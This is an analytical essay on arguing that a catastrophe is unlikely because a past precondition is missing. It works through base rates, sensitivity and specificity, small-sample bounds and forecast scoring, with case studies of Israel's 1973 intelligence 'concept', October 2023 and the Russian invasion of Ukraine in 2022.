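# How reliable is arguing that a catastrophe is unlikely because its historical preconditions are absent

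## What the argument says and how its reliability can be measured

Analysts who judge the risk of wars, financial crises and epidemics often argue that another disaster is unlikely because a circumstance shared by earlier ones is absent today. In 1973, Israeli intelligence expected no war as long as Egypt lacked bombers and missiles. Balanced budgets reassured observers of East Asia before the 1997 crisis, and health officials have taken comfort when a virus does not spread before symptoms appear. People now make the same kind of argument about artificial intelligence, for example that current models lack the abilities needed to cause serious harm, or that AI has no drive to dominate and there is no precedent for it doing so.

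The argument is not a fallacy. It often comes out right, sometimes for good reasons, and someone who ignored it altogether would worry about a great many things that cannot happen. The useful question is how much safety a given absence buys. In its bare form the argument has three steps:

1. Catastrophes of kind C had precondition X.
2. X is absent now.
3. So C is unlikely.

A precondition is a circumstance that someone claims must exist before a given kind of catastrophe can happen. The three steps together make up the argument of reassurance from a missing precondition.

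### Necessary condition or past regularity

The first step causes most of the trouble, because "had" can mean two things. It can mean that X is necessary, so the event cannot happen without it, just as a house with nothing flammable in it cannot catch fire. It can also mean only that X was present in the known cases, whether or not the event needs it. If the last three house fires in a street all began with a short-circuit, a householder who replaces the wiring has some reason to feel safer, but the house can still catch fire in another way.

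The short-circuit example comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie 1965) observes that investigators who blame a fire on a short-circuit mean that it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together enough to cause the fire. The set also included inflammable material nearby and the lack of a sprinkler in the right spot. The investigators do not mean that the fire needed a short-circuit, because they know that other sets would also have been enough, such as one with an overturned oil stove. Removing the short-circuit disables every set that contains it but leaves the others intact. Those other sets are substitute routes, which are causal paths to the same catastrophe that do not involve the supposed precondition. A precondition is strictly necessary only if it belongs to every sufficient set.

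To say that a condition is necessary for an outcome is to make a claim about every way the outcome can happen. A series of fires that all began in the wiring can't establish that fires require faulty wiring, because it doesn't show whether a stove could also start one. Knowledge of how fires start can establish what they require. Scholars still make claims of necessity freely. *Necessary Conditions* (2008), a review of the book Gary Goertz edited with Harvey Starr, reports that Goertz counted more than 150 of them in three decades of social science.

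Even a good argument that a precondition is necessary leaves some risk, because the argument may be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) calculate the probability of a catastrophe as its probability if the argument is sound times the chance that the argument is sound, plus its probability if the argument is flawed times the chance of a flaw. In their example, a report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. Suppose the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance given that flaw. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

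"X is necessary, and X is absent" is the extreme case, since it makes the risk exactly zero if it is sound. But someone who is 90% sure that X is necessary, and who thinks the risk without X would be 1% if it is not, should put the risk at 0.1%. That estimate depends entirely on those two judgments, which the word "necessary" tends to hide. Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction must raise it, even though a flaw in an argument can in principle mean less risk. They add that a second, independent argument shrinks the remaining risk. Two missing preconditions are therefore much stronger evidence of safety than one, if the arguments based on them would fail for unrelated reasons.

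### What an absence does to the probability

For a past regularity the calculation needs three numbers. The base rate, P(C), is how often the catastrophe happens per year or per case, before anyone knows about preconditions. Sensitivity is the share of catastrophes in which X was present beforehand. Specificity is the share of uneventful periods in which X was absent. Bayes' rule then gives the risk when X is missing:

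P(C | no X) = P(C) × (1 − sensitivity) / [P(C) × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − P(C)) × specificity]

If the base rate is 2%, 20 of every 1,000 country-years contain a catastrophe and 980 do not. With a specificity of 80%, X is absent in 784 of those 980. If sensitivity is 90%, X is present before 18 of the catastrophes and absent before 2. The 786 country-years without X then include 2 catastrophes, a risk of about 0.25%, or an eighth of the base rate. If sensitivity is only 60%, there are 8 catastrophes in the 792 country-years without X, a risk of about 1%, or half the base rate.

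An analyst who said "unlikely" would have been right in both versions, and would have been right even if the precondition were worthless. If X had been missing before all 20 catastrophes, the risk without X would have been 20 in 804, or 2.5%. That is slightly higher than the base rate, but a catastrophe would still have been unlikely by any ordinary standard. When a catastrophe is rare, the argument's conclusion is nearly always true, whether or not X is a real precondition.

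Specificity gets less attention than it deserves. If sensitivity stays at 90% but X is also present in 80% of quiet years, specificity falls to 20% and the risk without X rises to 1%. At a specificity of 10%, the risk without X is 2%, the same as the base rate, so the absence of X provides no information. In general, an absence lowers the risk only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. A feature that was present before nine out of ten disasters can therefore be mistaken for a precondition if no one checks how often it was present in quiet years.

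The argument's reliability also depends on how long a period the forecast covers. The 0.25% risk applies to a year in which X is absent. In the same example, the risk in years with X is 18 in 214, or 8.4%. If X is slow to appear, as a fleet of bombers is, its absence this year is evidence about next year's risk too. If X can appear within weeks, a forecast for the coming decade should be close to the base rate, even if X is absent now.

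### How little a short record proves

Sensitivity is usually estimated from a handful of past cases in which X was always present. A perfect record in so few cases doesn't show that the sensitivity is 100%.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) showed surgeons how to put an upper bound on the risk of a complication that has not occurred in a series of operations. If the complication has probability p in each case, the chance that it does not occur in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the risk were any higher, a series without the complication would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. For more than about 30 cases, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut they credited to the statistician James Hanley. They applied the method to published series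 of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a catastrophic injury to a major blood vessel, and found upper bounds from 0.4% to 12%. They concluded that a small series provides hardly any evidence about safety.

For preconditions, the "event" is a catastrophe that occurs without X. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the share of catastrophes that occur without X when every known case had X. It also gives the risk if the share is that high, using the earlier base rate of 2% and specificity of 80%.

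| Past catastrophes, all with X | Upper bound on share without X | Risk without X at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 45% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.24% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.13% |

If X was present in all three recorded catastrophes of a given kind, most catastrophes of that kind could still happen without X. It takes thirty cases, all with X present, to bring the upper bound on the share that happen without it below 10%, and few kinds of war or pandemic have thirty well-documented examples.

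An upper bound is not a best guess, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against treating it as one. For events that have not yet occurred, it recommends using all the available information, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". Someone who understands why C needs X can reasonably estimate a sensitivity far above what three cases would support, but that estimate then rests on their understanding rather than on the three cases.

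Even these bounds can be too generous, for two reasons. First, the cases may not be independent. Three crises that struck neighbouring countries in the same year, through the same banks, are closer to one case than three. Second, people usually choose X after looking at the cases. If an analyst considers twenty circumstances unrelated to the catastrophe, each present half the time, on average two or three of them will have been present in all three cases by chance. The formula gives the right bound for a circumstance named in advance, but not for one chosen because it was present in every case.

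The bound's assumption that future cases resemble past ones matters more than either of these. It fails if a substitute route opens that leads to catastrophe without the usual precondition. If every household in the street rewires and then buys an oil stove, the share of past fires that began in the wiring no longer describes future fires, and a record of three hundred cases would be as misleading as a record of three. Such a route can open by chance, or it can be opened by an opponent who knows which precondition the other side is watching and so has a reason to find a way around it.

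### Testing a claim of necessity

Political scientists have argued about how to test such claims, mainly when studying revolutions and wars. Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz treated the problem statistically in *The Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2000). Among other things, they considered trivial necessary conditions, which are so common that they would have accompanied the outcome whether or not they mattered.

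Douglas Dion calculated how many cases are needed to test whether a condition is necessary for an outcome. His running example in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (2011), a Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, is the claim that social revolutions happen only where the state is in crisis. To test it, a researcher collects revolutions and looks for one without a crisis. Crises that led to no revolution are irrelevant, since a necessary condition makes the outcome possible but does not guarantee it. Dion then compares two hypotheses, that a crisis precedes every revolution and that a crisis precedes half of them, and treats them as equally likely at the start. One revolution preceded by a crisis raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 67%. Four in a row raise it to 94%, and five raise it above 95%.

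Dion's requirement of five cases sounds far more encouraging than the table above, where five cases leave the bound at 45%. The results differ because Dion's reader has ruled out in advance that crises precede 80% or 90% of revolutions, and those are the possibilities that matter for reassurance. When Dion sets the rival hypothesis at 90%, the required number of cases rises to 29. On his account, the sceptic who is hard to answer suspects that a brief search would turn up a state crisis almost anywhere. This worry that X is common is close to Braumoeller and Goertz's concern about triviality.

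Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, argued that every case in a carefully defined population helps, not only those with the outcome. This position is more useful for deciding how much the absence of a precondition should reassure us. Sensitivity can be estimated from the catastrophes alone, which are the cases Dion's procedure requires, but estimating specificity and the base rate also requires the quiet periods.

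A dispute over Latin American revolutions illustrates both points. Theda Skocpol had linked social revolution to foreign threat. Barbara Geddes checked nine Latin American countries and found two revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, with no defeat in war in the preceding twenty years. On that coding, foreign threat was not a necessary condition. But Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, pointed out that it could still be informative. Revolution followed one of the eight serious defeats. Among twenty-year periods without a defeat, two had a revolution and about 34 did not, a rate of roughly one in eighteen. A more inclusive count lowered that rate to one in 34.

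Revolution was thus less than half as common without a defeat as with one, but the absence of a defeat was only weak reassurance. When the formula is applied to Sekhon's narrower count, sensitivity is one in three and specificity is about 83%. The base rate across all the stretches is 6.8%, and the rate without a defeat is 5.5%, so learning that a country had suffered no recent defeat should have lowered an observer's estimate by about a fifth. The reduction is small because most stretches had no defeat, which keeps their rate close to the overall average. The figure is rough because the data contain only three revolutions, and Sekhon doubted that there was an obvious way to test the difference for statistical significance.

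Skocpol's defenders could save the claim that foreign threat is necessary for revolution by defining threat loosely enough to include Mexico and Nicaragua. Geddes objected that any such definition would also include dozens of countries that had no revolution. Dion is right that these extra cases don't bear on whether the condition is necessary, but they make it nearly useless for reassurance. A looser definition raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, and when a precondition is almost always present, its absence can rarely be cited as a reason to think revolution unlikely.

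### Scoring reassurance fairly

Disasters that nobody expected make a poor test of this kind of argument. Suppose an analyst puts the risk at 0.25% in each of 100 unrelated cases, and every estimate is correct. There is still a 22% chance that at least one of the disasters happens. If exactly one does, people will investigate it and probably write about it, but nobody will examine the other 99 forecasts.

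If the public looks at forecasts only after a calamity, always predicting calamity becomes a winning strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) names this problem and demonstrates it with a simulation of 10,000 cases. One forecaster knew everything that could be known about each case in advance. Another, the "extremist", had the same knowledge but added 2.5 to every forecast, on a scale where only 5% of outcomes exceeded 1.64. Over all the cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64), but on the most extreme 5% of outcomes it was smaller (1.16 against 1.35). *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that sorting forecasts into groups by what happened afterwards is enough to bias the evaluation.

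Experts can face personal consequences when the public isn't warned of a disaster. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court made the scientists' acquittal final only in November 2015.

A collection of famous failed reassurances contains only failures, so, like the extremist's scorecard, it cannot give a failure rate. It is worth studying because it can show how reassurances fail, but any estimate of how often they fail has to include the years when somebody correctly predicted that there would be no war.

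Counting successes alone is no better, because most reassurances come true simply because disasters are rare. In 1884, for example, John Finley issued 2,803 tornado forecasts for regions of the United States, 100 of which called for a tornado, and claimed an accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6%. NOAA's *Our Stories*, a history from the American weather and oceans agency, notes that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had forecast "no tornadoes" every time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the ensuing debate over how to score his forecasts as an important event in the history of checking forecasts.

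*Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, reports that Finley's forecasts were a 36% improvement over chance. The published scores imply that tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 warnings and 23 of his 2,703 all-clears. His all-clears were therefore right 99.1% of the time. A more informative measure is the risk of a tornado after an all-clear, which was 0.85%, about half the base rate of 1.8%.

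An argument from a missing precondition should also be tested by whether it beats the base rate, and scoring rules make that test precise. Under the logarithmic score, a standard rule discussed by Lerch and colleagues, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Forecasters can't expect to gain under this rule by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. Suppose an analyst says 0.25% whenever X is absent, while a rival ignores X and always says 2%. The analyst gains about 0.018 on the rival in each quiet year and loses about 2.1 in a year with a disaster. The 0.25% forecast therefore scores better only if, when X is absent, there are more than about 118 quiet years per disaster. A forecast of 1% would need only about 68 quiet years per disaster to break even with the rival.

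If the absence of X were worthless as evidence and the true risk stayed at 2% a year, a run of 100 correct yearly reassurances would still happen 13% of the time, and it would take a run of about 150 to rule out that level of risk with 95% confidence. Hardly anyone who reasons about wars or pandemics has 150 comparable forecasts to check, so the track record alone will seldom show whether a particular reassurance was well founded or lucky. Any judgment also has to rely heavily on the details of individual cases, especially what the precondition was supposed to do and how the catastrophe happened, or failed to happen, without it.

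## Israel in 1973: no war expected while Egypt lacked bombers and missiles

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula and Syria wanted to recover the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had captured in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israel had the upper hand when the fighting ended 19 days later, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers had died. The day before the attack, Israel's Directorate of Military Intelligence still rated the probability of war as low.

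That estimate rested on an assessment that Israelis came to call "the concept". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry chaired by the head of Israel's Supreme Court, it had two parts. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, and especially to paralyse the Israeli air force by attacking its main airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. In 1973 Egypt did not seem to have that air power, so the directorate expected neither country to attack.

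### Why the assessment was reasonable

In June 1967 Israeli pilots destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and Israeli tanks then crossed Sinai in four days. *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a US Army history by Gawrych, puts Egypt's losses at 85% of its air force and 80% of its ground equipment. In January 1970, during the lower-level fighting known as the War of Attrition, Israel bombed Egypt's heartland and Egypt could not stop it. Israel still had a large advantage in the air in 1973. Its pilots flew about 200 hours a year and Egyptian pilots about 70, and the Soviet Union refused to supply Egypt with its more advanced aircraft.

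The supposed precondition had a clear mechanism behind it. Without a competitive air force, an Egyptian army in the open desert would be defenseless against Israeli aircraft. Without long-range weapons, Egypt could not threaten Tel Aviv to deter Israel from bombing Cairo.

The analysts also had good evidence that Egypt's leaders saw things this way. Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, traces the concept to material from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. An *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian cites a report that Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, told Soviet leaders in October 1971 that he needed new equipment to answer Israeli strikes in depth.

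The concept accurately described what the Egyptian high command thought it needed in early 1972. At a meeting that January, Sadat's war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, argued against going to war soon, partly because the air force could not challenge Israel's. Gawrych reports that the army's own studies predicted 17,000 casualties in crossing the Suez Canal, while Soviet calculations ran as high as 35,000 in the first four days. Most of the senior commanders wanted to wait until they could retake Sinai in a single campaign.

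The concept had also been right several times. Sadat had twice proclaimed a year of decision and then done nothing, and an alarm in the spring of 1973 passed without war. This record was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because even if the risk of war had been 25% a year after the ceasefire of August 1970, there would have been a 42% chance of three years without war. The history of the conflict also did not show that Egypt needed air superiority for every kind of fighting, since Egypt had fought the War of Attrition without it. The case for the concept depended on the mechanism and on Marwan's documents, and both concerned a particular kind of war.

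### A smaller war

Although Egypt could not win a war, Sadat wanted to fight one to inflict heavy losses, undermine Israel's belief that its army could hold the captured land indefinitely, and shock the United States into pressing Israel to negotiate. In June 1971 he told his commanders to plan within their capabilities. He said, admitting that he was exaggerating, that crossing the canal and holding "even ten centimeters" of Sinai would transform Egypt's political position. On the eve of the war, Sadat's *A Strategic Directive* (1973) ordered his forces to break the ceasefire, inflict the greatest possible losses, and liberate the occupied land in stages as their strength grew.

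Gawrych dates the decision to the second half of 1972. Sadiq refused to accept a limited war at a stormy meeting of the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces on 24 October, and Sadat dismissed him. Consistent with this date, Reuters (1972) reported that Sadat announced the minister's resignation on 26 October and that his replacement, Ahmed Ismail, attended his first cabinet meeting two days later. Detailed planning began in November, eleven months before the attack.

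The new plan got around Egypt's weakness in the air. Anti-aircraft missiles near the canal could cover the sky for about 20 km into Sinai, so the planners limited the first advance to a strip 12 to 15 km deep. There, the missiles would give Egyptian troops rough parity with the Israeli air force without Egypt having to win an air battle. The mountain passes that control the routes across Sinai lay 50 to 55 km from the canal, well beyond the missiles' cover, and the planners left them for a possible second phase.

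The plan also dealt with Israel's ground defences. Egyptian infantry carried portable anti-tank missiles, because Israel's armoured brigades counterattacked with too little infantry and artillery to suppress soldiers on foot. Israeli planners thought Egypt would need at least 24 hours to get through the huge sand ramparts on the Israeli side of the canal. A young Egyptian officer had suggested washing the sand away with pumps, and the pumps cut a gap in about two hours. A simultaneous Syrian attack would make Israel divide its forces.

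Egypt had found another way to go to war. It had needed air power to protect its troops in the desert, but over a short distance ground-based anti-aircraft missiles could protect them too. Air power was a precondition for the older plan to reconquer Sinai, but Israeli analysts had treated it as a precondition for any war. They may well have been right about the older plan. When Egyptian tanks advanced towards the passes on 14 October, largely beyond their missile cover, they suffered heavy losses.

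Sadat had a strong motive to find a plan that didn't need the missing aircraft. Sadiq's approach would have meant waiting five to ten years, and Sadat thought neither Egypt's economy nor his own position could withstand the delay. An analyst who asks only whether an enemy has acquired a weapon will miss a decision to fight without it.

Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) describes the concept more generally, as the belief that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. That version failed for a related reason. Israelis took winning to mean retaking territory by force, but Sadat could lose on the battlefield and still gain in negotiations.

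### Was the precondition really absent?

The argument also assumes that someone can tell whether the precondition is present. In 1973 this was hard, and historians still disagree about when Egypt received its Scuds, Soviet missiles with a range of about 300 km. Gawrych says they arrived in mid-September 1973, while Oren says they were in Egypt from early summer. In a CIA memorandum of 30 October 1973, *Soviet Nuclear Weapons in Egypt?*, analysts said the Scuds might have been shipped as early as July. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, Israel learned of the transfer about two weeks before the attack.

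The concept fails whichever of these dates is used, because even the earliest is more than half a year after Sadat dismissed Sadiq and ordered preparations for a limited war. The plan also did not depend on the missiles. The Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* reproduces the Mossad's report of a meeting with its source on 5 October, the day before the war. The source said Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational and would play no part in the attack.

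It is also unclear which capability the analysts should have been watching for. According to the CIA memorandum, the Scud with a conventional warhead was too inaccurate to be much use against military targets, though it could threaten cities. It could therefore deter Israel from bombing Cairo but not paralyse Israeli airfields, the capability that the Agranat Commission's version of the concept required. Egypt also already had some means of retaliation. The Mossad's source said that if Israel struck deep inside Egypt, Tu-16 bombers would approach from the sea at low altitude and fire missiles at Tel Aviv.

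*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), based on the minutes of government and General Staff meetings, argues that the condition for war was already met in April 1973, when Egypt received Mirages borrowed from Libya and Hunters borrowed from Iraq. It says Israel's leaders understood this, and that the government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. Oren, however, thinks the aircraft were too few and too restricted in their use to have satisfied Sadat. If the 2013 article is right, the directorate's own condition for war had been met six months before the attack, yet in the autumn the directorate again took reassurance from the belief that it had not.

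### How the analysts explained the warnings away

In late September King Hussein of Jordan met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, and warned her of an attack. By early October the Egyptian and Syrian armies had massed on Israel's borders in unprecedented numbers. On the night of 4 October Israel's military intelligence directorate learned that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. According to minutes reported by Israel National News, the directorate's head, Eli Zeira, told a General Staff meeting before the war that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in Egypt and Syria.

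On 5 October the directorate issued a review that listed many of these signs. In the fortieth paragraph, it conceded that the Egyptian deployment looked like preparation for an attack. But it added that, as far as it could judge, Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces, so the probability that Egypt meant to resume fighting was low. By then, five of the directorate's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the review's readers did not know that.

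The Agranat Commission found that the analysts had explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive. The first explanation had some support, because Egypt had held similar exercises before and a comparable build-up in May had led to nothing. The Soviet evacuation was much harder to explain this way. Suppose an analyst correctly put the risk of war at 0.25% before seeing any of the signs, and the signs together were 100 times as likely if war was coming as if it was not. The analyst should then have raised the estimate to 20%. A missing precondition can justify a low starting estimate, but in the 5 October review the analysts used it to dismiss later evidence.

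The second half of the concept, that Syria would not fight without Egypt, made things worse. Israeli analysts believed Egypt was not going to fight, so they concluded that the Syrian build-up had to be defensive. According to Cohen and Davis's *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, American analysts reasoned the same way, and on the day of the attack a CIA bulletin listed the warning signs and then concluded that starting a war made little sense for Sadat. The claim about Syria was correct, since Syria attacked together with Egypt. But it was reassuring only if Egypt was not going to fight, so it gave no additional safety.

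Zeira knew that the concept might be wrong. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records him calling an Egyptian attack "an illogical act" and adding that logic did not always work in the region. He told the Agranat Commission that he relied on certain secret sources to give him an unambiguous sign if his analysts were mistaken. These included listening devices inside Egypt. Several scholars and former officers say he was reluctant to switch them on because he thought an attack unlikely and did not want to put them at risk. Zeira denied this. If the scholars and officers are right, he held back a means of testing the concept partly because he believed it. The devices ran for only a few hours in the last days before the war and picked up nothing unusual, which officials took as further reassurance.

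The army had planned on a promise of about 48 hours' warning, enough to mobilise the reserves, but it received less than ten. On the night of 5 October, the Mossad's source reported that the attack would come the next day. At about 4:30 in the morning, Zeira notified the army that war would begin at 18:00, but it began four hours earlier.

### The commission's finding and its critics

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure: an "obdurate adherence" to a concept that had become obsolete, an unjustified promise that the directorate would always give enough warning, and a failure to evaluate the warnings that arrived. It recommended removing David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, as well as Zeira and his head of research. It also faulted the army for having no detailed plan for its regular forces alone to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts.

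Oren argues that the commission overstated the importance of the concept. Its terms of reference left out Meir's diplomacy, and it blamed officers but spared her government. More importantly, he says, Israel's leaders had set aside the "low probability" estimate about 36 hours before the war and were working on the assumption that an attack might be coming. They still did not call up the reserves, because they believed the regular army could stop an attack without them. Kipnis (2023) similarly attributes part of the unpreparedness to a political dictate imposed on the military long before the war, rather than to intelligence.

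These objections persuasively explain why Israel was so badly prepared, but they do less to defend the inference itself, because the directorate kept using Egypt's supposed view of the balance of forces as its reason for expecting no war. It is also hard to believe that the leaders would have waited to mobilise if their only body for evaluating intelligence had told them war was likely.

Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, makes a different criticism, arguing that British and American analysts understood Sadat's intentions well, including his interest in a limited war for political ends, but did not take them seriously because they underestimated his army. For example, a general in British defence intelligence rejected a young colonel's prediction of an attack because the Israelis considered their canal defences impregnable. Her evidence covers only British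 and American analysts, and Israeli analysts seem to have missed the change in strategy as well. Still, it suggests that knowing about the limited plan would not have been enough. Analysts also had to see that missiles, pumps and infantry made the plan workable, and anyone who thought that no Egyptian force could hold even 10 km of Sinai would still have thought war unlikely.

### October 2023

Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the 1973 war began, and many Israelis immediately compared the two. The Israeli military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that it had believed Hamas was deterred and more interested in calm and economic relief than in a full-scale war. At worst, it expected ground raids by a few dozen attackers at a handful of points, but more than 5,000 people crossed the border that day. Israeli intelligence had obtained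 Hamas's plan for a mass assault well in advance but treated it as an aspiration beyond the group's abilities. In November 2025, a review panel led by the reserve general Sami Turgeman also counted the mistaken picture of Hamas and the handling of the plan among the main causes.

The 2023 error was only partly the same. In 1973 the analysts thought Egypt needed a specific capability before it would attack, and they missed a change of plan that made this unnecessary. In 2023 the supposedly missing precondition was mainly a motive, which is much harder to observe than a fleet of bombers. The analysts in 1973 also went on believing Marwan's stolen documents after Egypt had abandoned the plan they described, while those in 2023 discounted a stolen Hamas document that described the coming attack. The closest resemblance is that both times the reassured army kept thin forces at the border because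 it expected intelligence to give it time to reinforce them.

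## Ukraine in 2022: no invasion expected with too few troops and such high costs

Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south on 24 February 2022. It had annexed Crimea in 2014 and backed separatists in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east, so the question that winter was whether it would attack the rest of the country.

In April 2021 Russia massed troops near the border and then sent most of them back to their bases, according to American intelligence officials interviewed by The Intercept (2022). Observers who had dismissed the move as sabre-rattling were right. But the troops returned in the autumn and numbered 90,000 by early November, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). From then until the invasion, analysts who thought a full-scale attack unlikely argued mainly that the force was too small to take and hold Ukraine and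 that the costs were too high for a cautious leadership.

### Too few troops

In *Center for Defense Strategies*, an analysis named after their Ukrainian think tank, Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and Pavliuchyk counted about 127,000 Russian troops around Ukraine on 23 January 2022, but thought a full-scale offensive would need several hundred thousand. They also saw no strategic reserves, no mobilisation, no tested wartime command system and no sign that field hospitals were ready. They concluded that a large operation could not take place for at least two or three weeks and was unlikely at any time in 2022.

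The Lowy Institute (2022), an Australian think tank, published a similar argument the same month. It compared the 127,000 Russian troops with about 125,000 Ukrainian troops in eastern Ukraine and said an invasion force should be at least three times as large as the defending force. It still expected the Russians to advance rapidly if they attacked, and thought their main difficulties would come afterwards, among a hostile population.

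On 25 January Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, told a television channel that Russia had formed no strike groups and was unlikely to attack soon (TASS, *Ukrainian defense minister sees no threat of Russian invasion in near future*). His government feared panic and economic damage, so he may have been less confident in private.

Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and colleagues (2022) returned to the question in a second *Center for Defense Strategies* analysis on 12 February, twelve days before the invasion. They now counted about 147,000 troops and still thought this too few to capture all or much of Ukraine. They granted that the force was theoretically large enough to advance on Kyiv, but judged such an attack unlikely because Russia would suffer huge losses and could not hold a city of more than three million people, many of them ready to resist.

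### Too high a price

The argument from costs was more common among experts. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed forecasts made between late 2021 and the invasion by scholars of war and deterrence, military analysts at think tanks, and specialists on Russia and Eastern Europe. They concentrated on prominent work in English and added some Russian forecasts. Most of the sample consisted of short reports and media statements, since academic articles take too long to publish. The sample was not random, and they did not report a count. They judged that experts overwhelmingly expected no all-out invasion, and that a great many of the forecasts, possibly a vast majority, explicitly relied on its costs.

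The Russia scholars Samuel Greene and Graeme Robertson argued in the *Washington Post* in 2021 that Putin tended to avoid such risks and costs. Eugene Chausovsky of the Newlines Institute wrote that year that Russia's leaders had been "rather conservative and risk-averse" in using force. In early 2022 the editor Harun Yilmaz wrote that Russia's leaders knew the country lacked the means for a large-scale war.

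The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, made one of the more careful forecasts. It predicted that Russia would not try to conquer all of Ukraine that winter, first on 9 December 2021 (Ponomarenko 2021, *US think tank*) and again on 27 January 2022 (Kagan, Clark and colleagues 2022, *Putin's Likely Course of Action in Ukraine*). Kagan and colleagues accepted that Russia's preparations could support a massive invasion, but they thought an open move into the occupied Donbas, perhaps with air and missile strikes elsewhere, would hurt Russia less and divide NATO more. They also noted that the battalions gathering in the north came from many brigades and had held few large exercises together.

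The cost estimates were largely right. On 25 November 2021 Ivan Timofeev, who heads the Russian International Affairs Council, concluded that Russia would not attack because an invasion would have seven likely consequences, including a long war, unprecedented sanctions, Western aid to Ukraine and a more united Ukrainian society. After Russia invaded, he wrote in The Moscow Times that all seven had come about in one form or another.

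Driedger and Polianskii reach the same conclusion about the forecasts in general. The war did Russia enormous harm, and Russia's leaders had plenty of information suggesting that it would. The forecasters misjudged those leaders in two ways. They underestimated the leaders' acceptance of risk, meaning willingness to choose a gamble over a safer option of equal expected value. Driedger's research found that this willingness had grown since the mid-2000s, through the attacks on Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014. The forecasters also missed the leaders' misplaced certainty, which made the war look less harmful to Russia and more predictable than it was. For instance, Russia failed to move significant assets out of Western institutions before the attack, and its foreign minister later said that nobody could have predicted such harsh sanctions.

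It is hard to tell how much each error contributed, because a leader who wrongly expects few losses from a war doesn't need an unusual appetite for risk to start one. Driedger and Polianskii admit that they too had thought a full-scale invasion unlikely, largely because of how much Russia stood to lose.

### What success needs and what an attempt needs

The argument from troop numbers was a good forecast of how the invasion would go. An analysis by two Ukrainian researchers and an American colleague for the Modern War Institute at West Point found that Russia had sent too few battle groups to conquer a country as large as Ukraine. Russian troops failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area within weeks. In August 2022 Reznikov said that Russia had never formed proper strike groups, with the hospitals, command bodies and supply chains they require. Ukrinform's *Russia went for Feb 24 invasion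 before forming strike groupings* reports that he thought this was part of why Ukraine had won back the north.

When Russia attacked on 24 February, it still lacked the troops that Reznikov had cited in January as a precondition. An invasion needs enough troops to succeed, but a leader can attempt one with fewer if he believes he will succeed and has enough to cross the border. A failed invasion can still be a catastrophe for the country invaded.

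Putin seems to have believed this. CIA director William Burns told Congress in March 2022 that Putin had been confident of a "quick, decisive victory at minimum cost". According to PBS, Burns also said that Putin had counted on seizing Kyiv within two days. Russia apparently went ahead with a plan that needed more troops than it had, whereas Egypt in 1973 had changed its plan so that it no longer needed the missing aircraft.

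An analyst who predicts that there will be no invasion because it would fail is assuming that the leader sees the situation in roughly the same way. Suppose the chance of an attack is 2% if he does and 60% if he expects an easy victory. If the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that he expects an easy victory, the total risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 19%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the leader is mistaken. Becoming more certain that the invasion would fail lowers this figure only if it also changes the analyst's estimate of what the leader believes.

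The argument from costs depends on the same assumption about Ukrainian resistance, so the two arguments supported each other much less than they seemed to. A leader who expects Ukrainians to give up quickly will think that he needs fewer troops and that the invasion will do Russia less harm. Zagorodnyuk and colleagues used both arguments and wrote that Putin and his team would not invade if they could still think rationally. But a rational leader can decide to invade if he wrongly expects little resistance.

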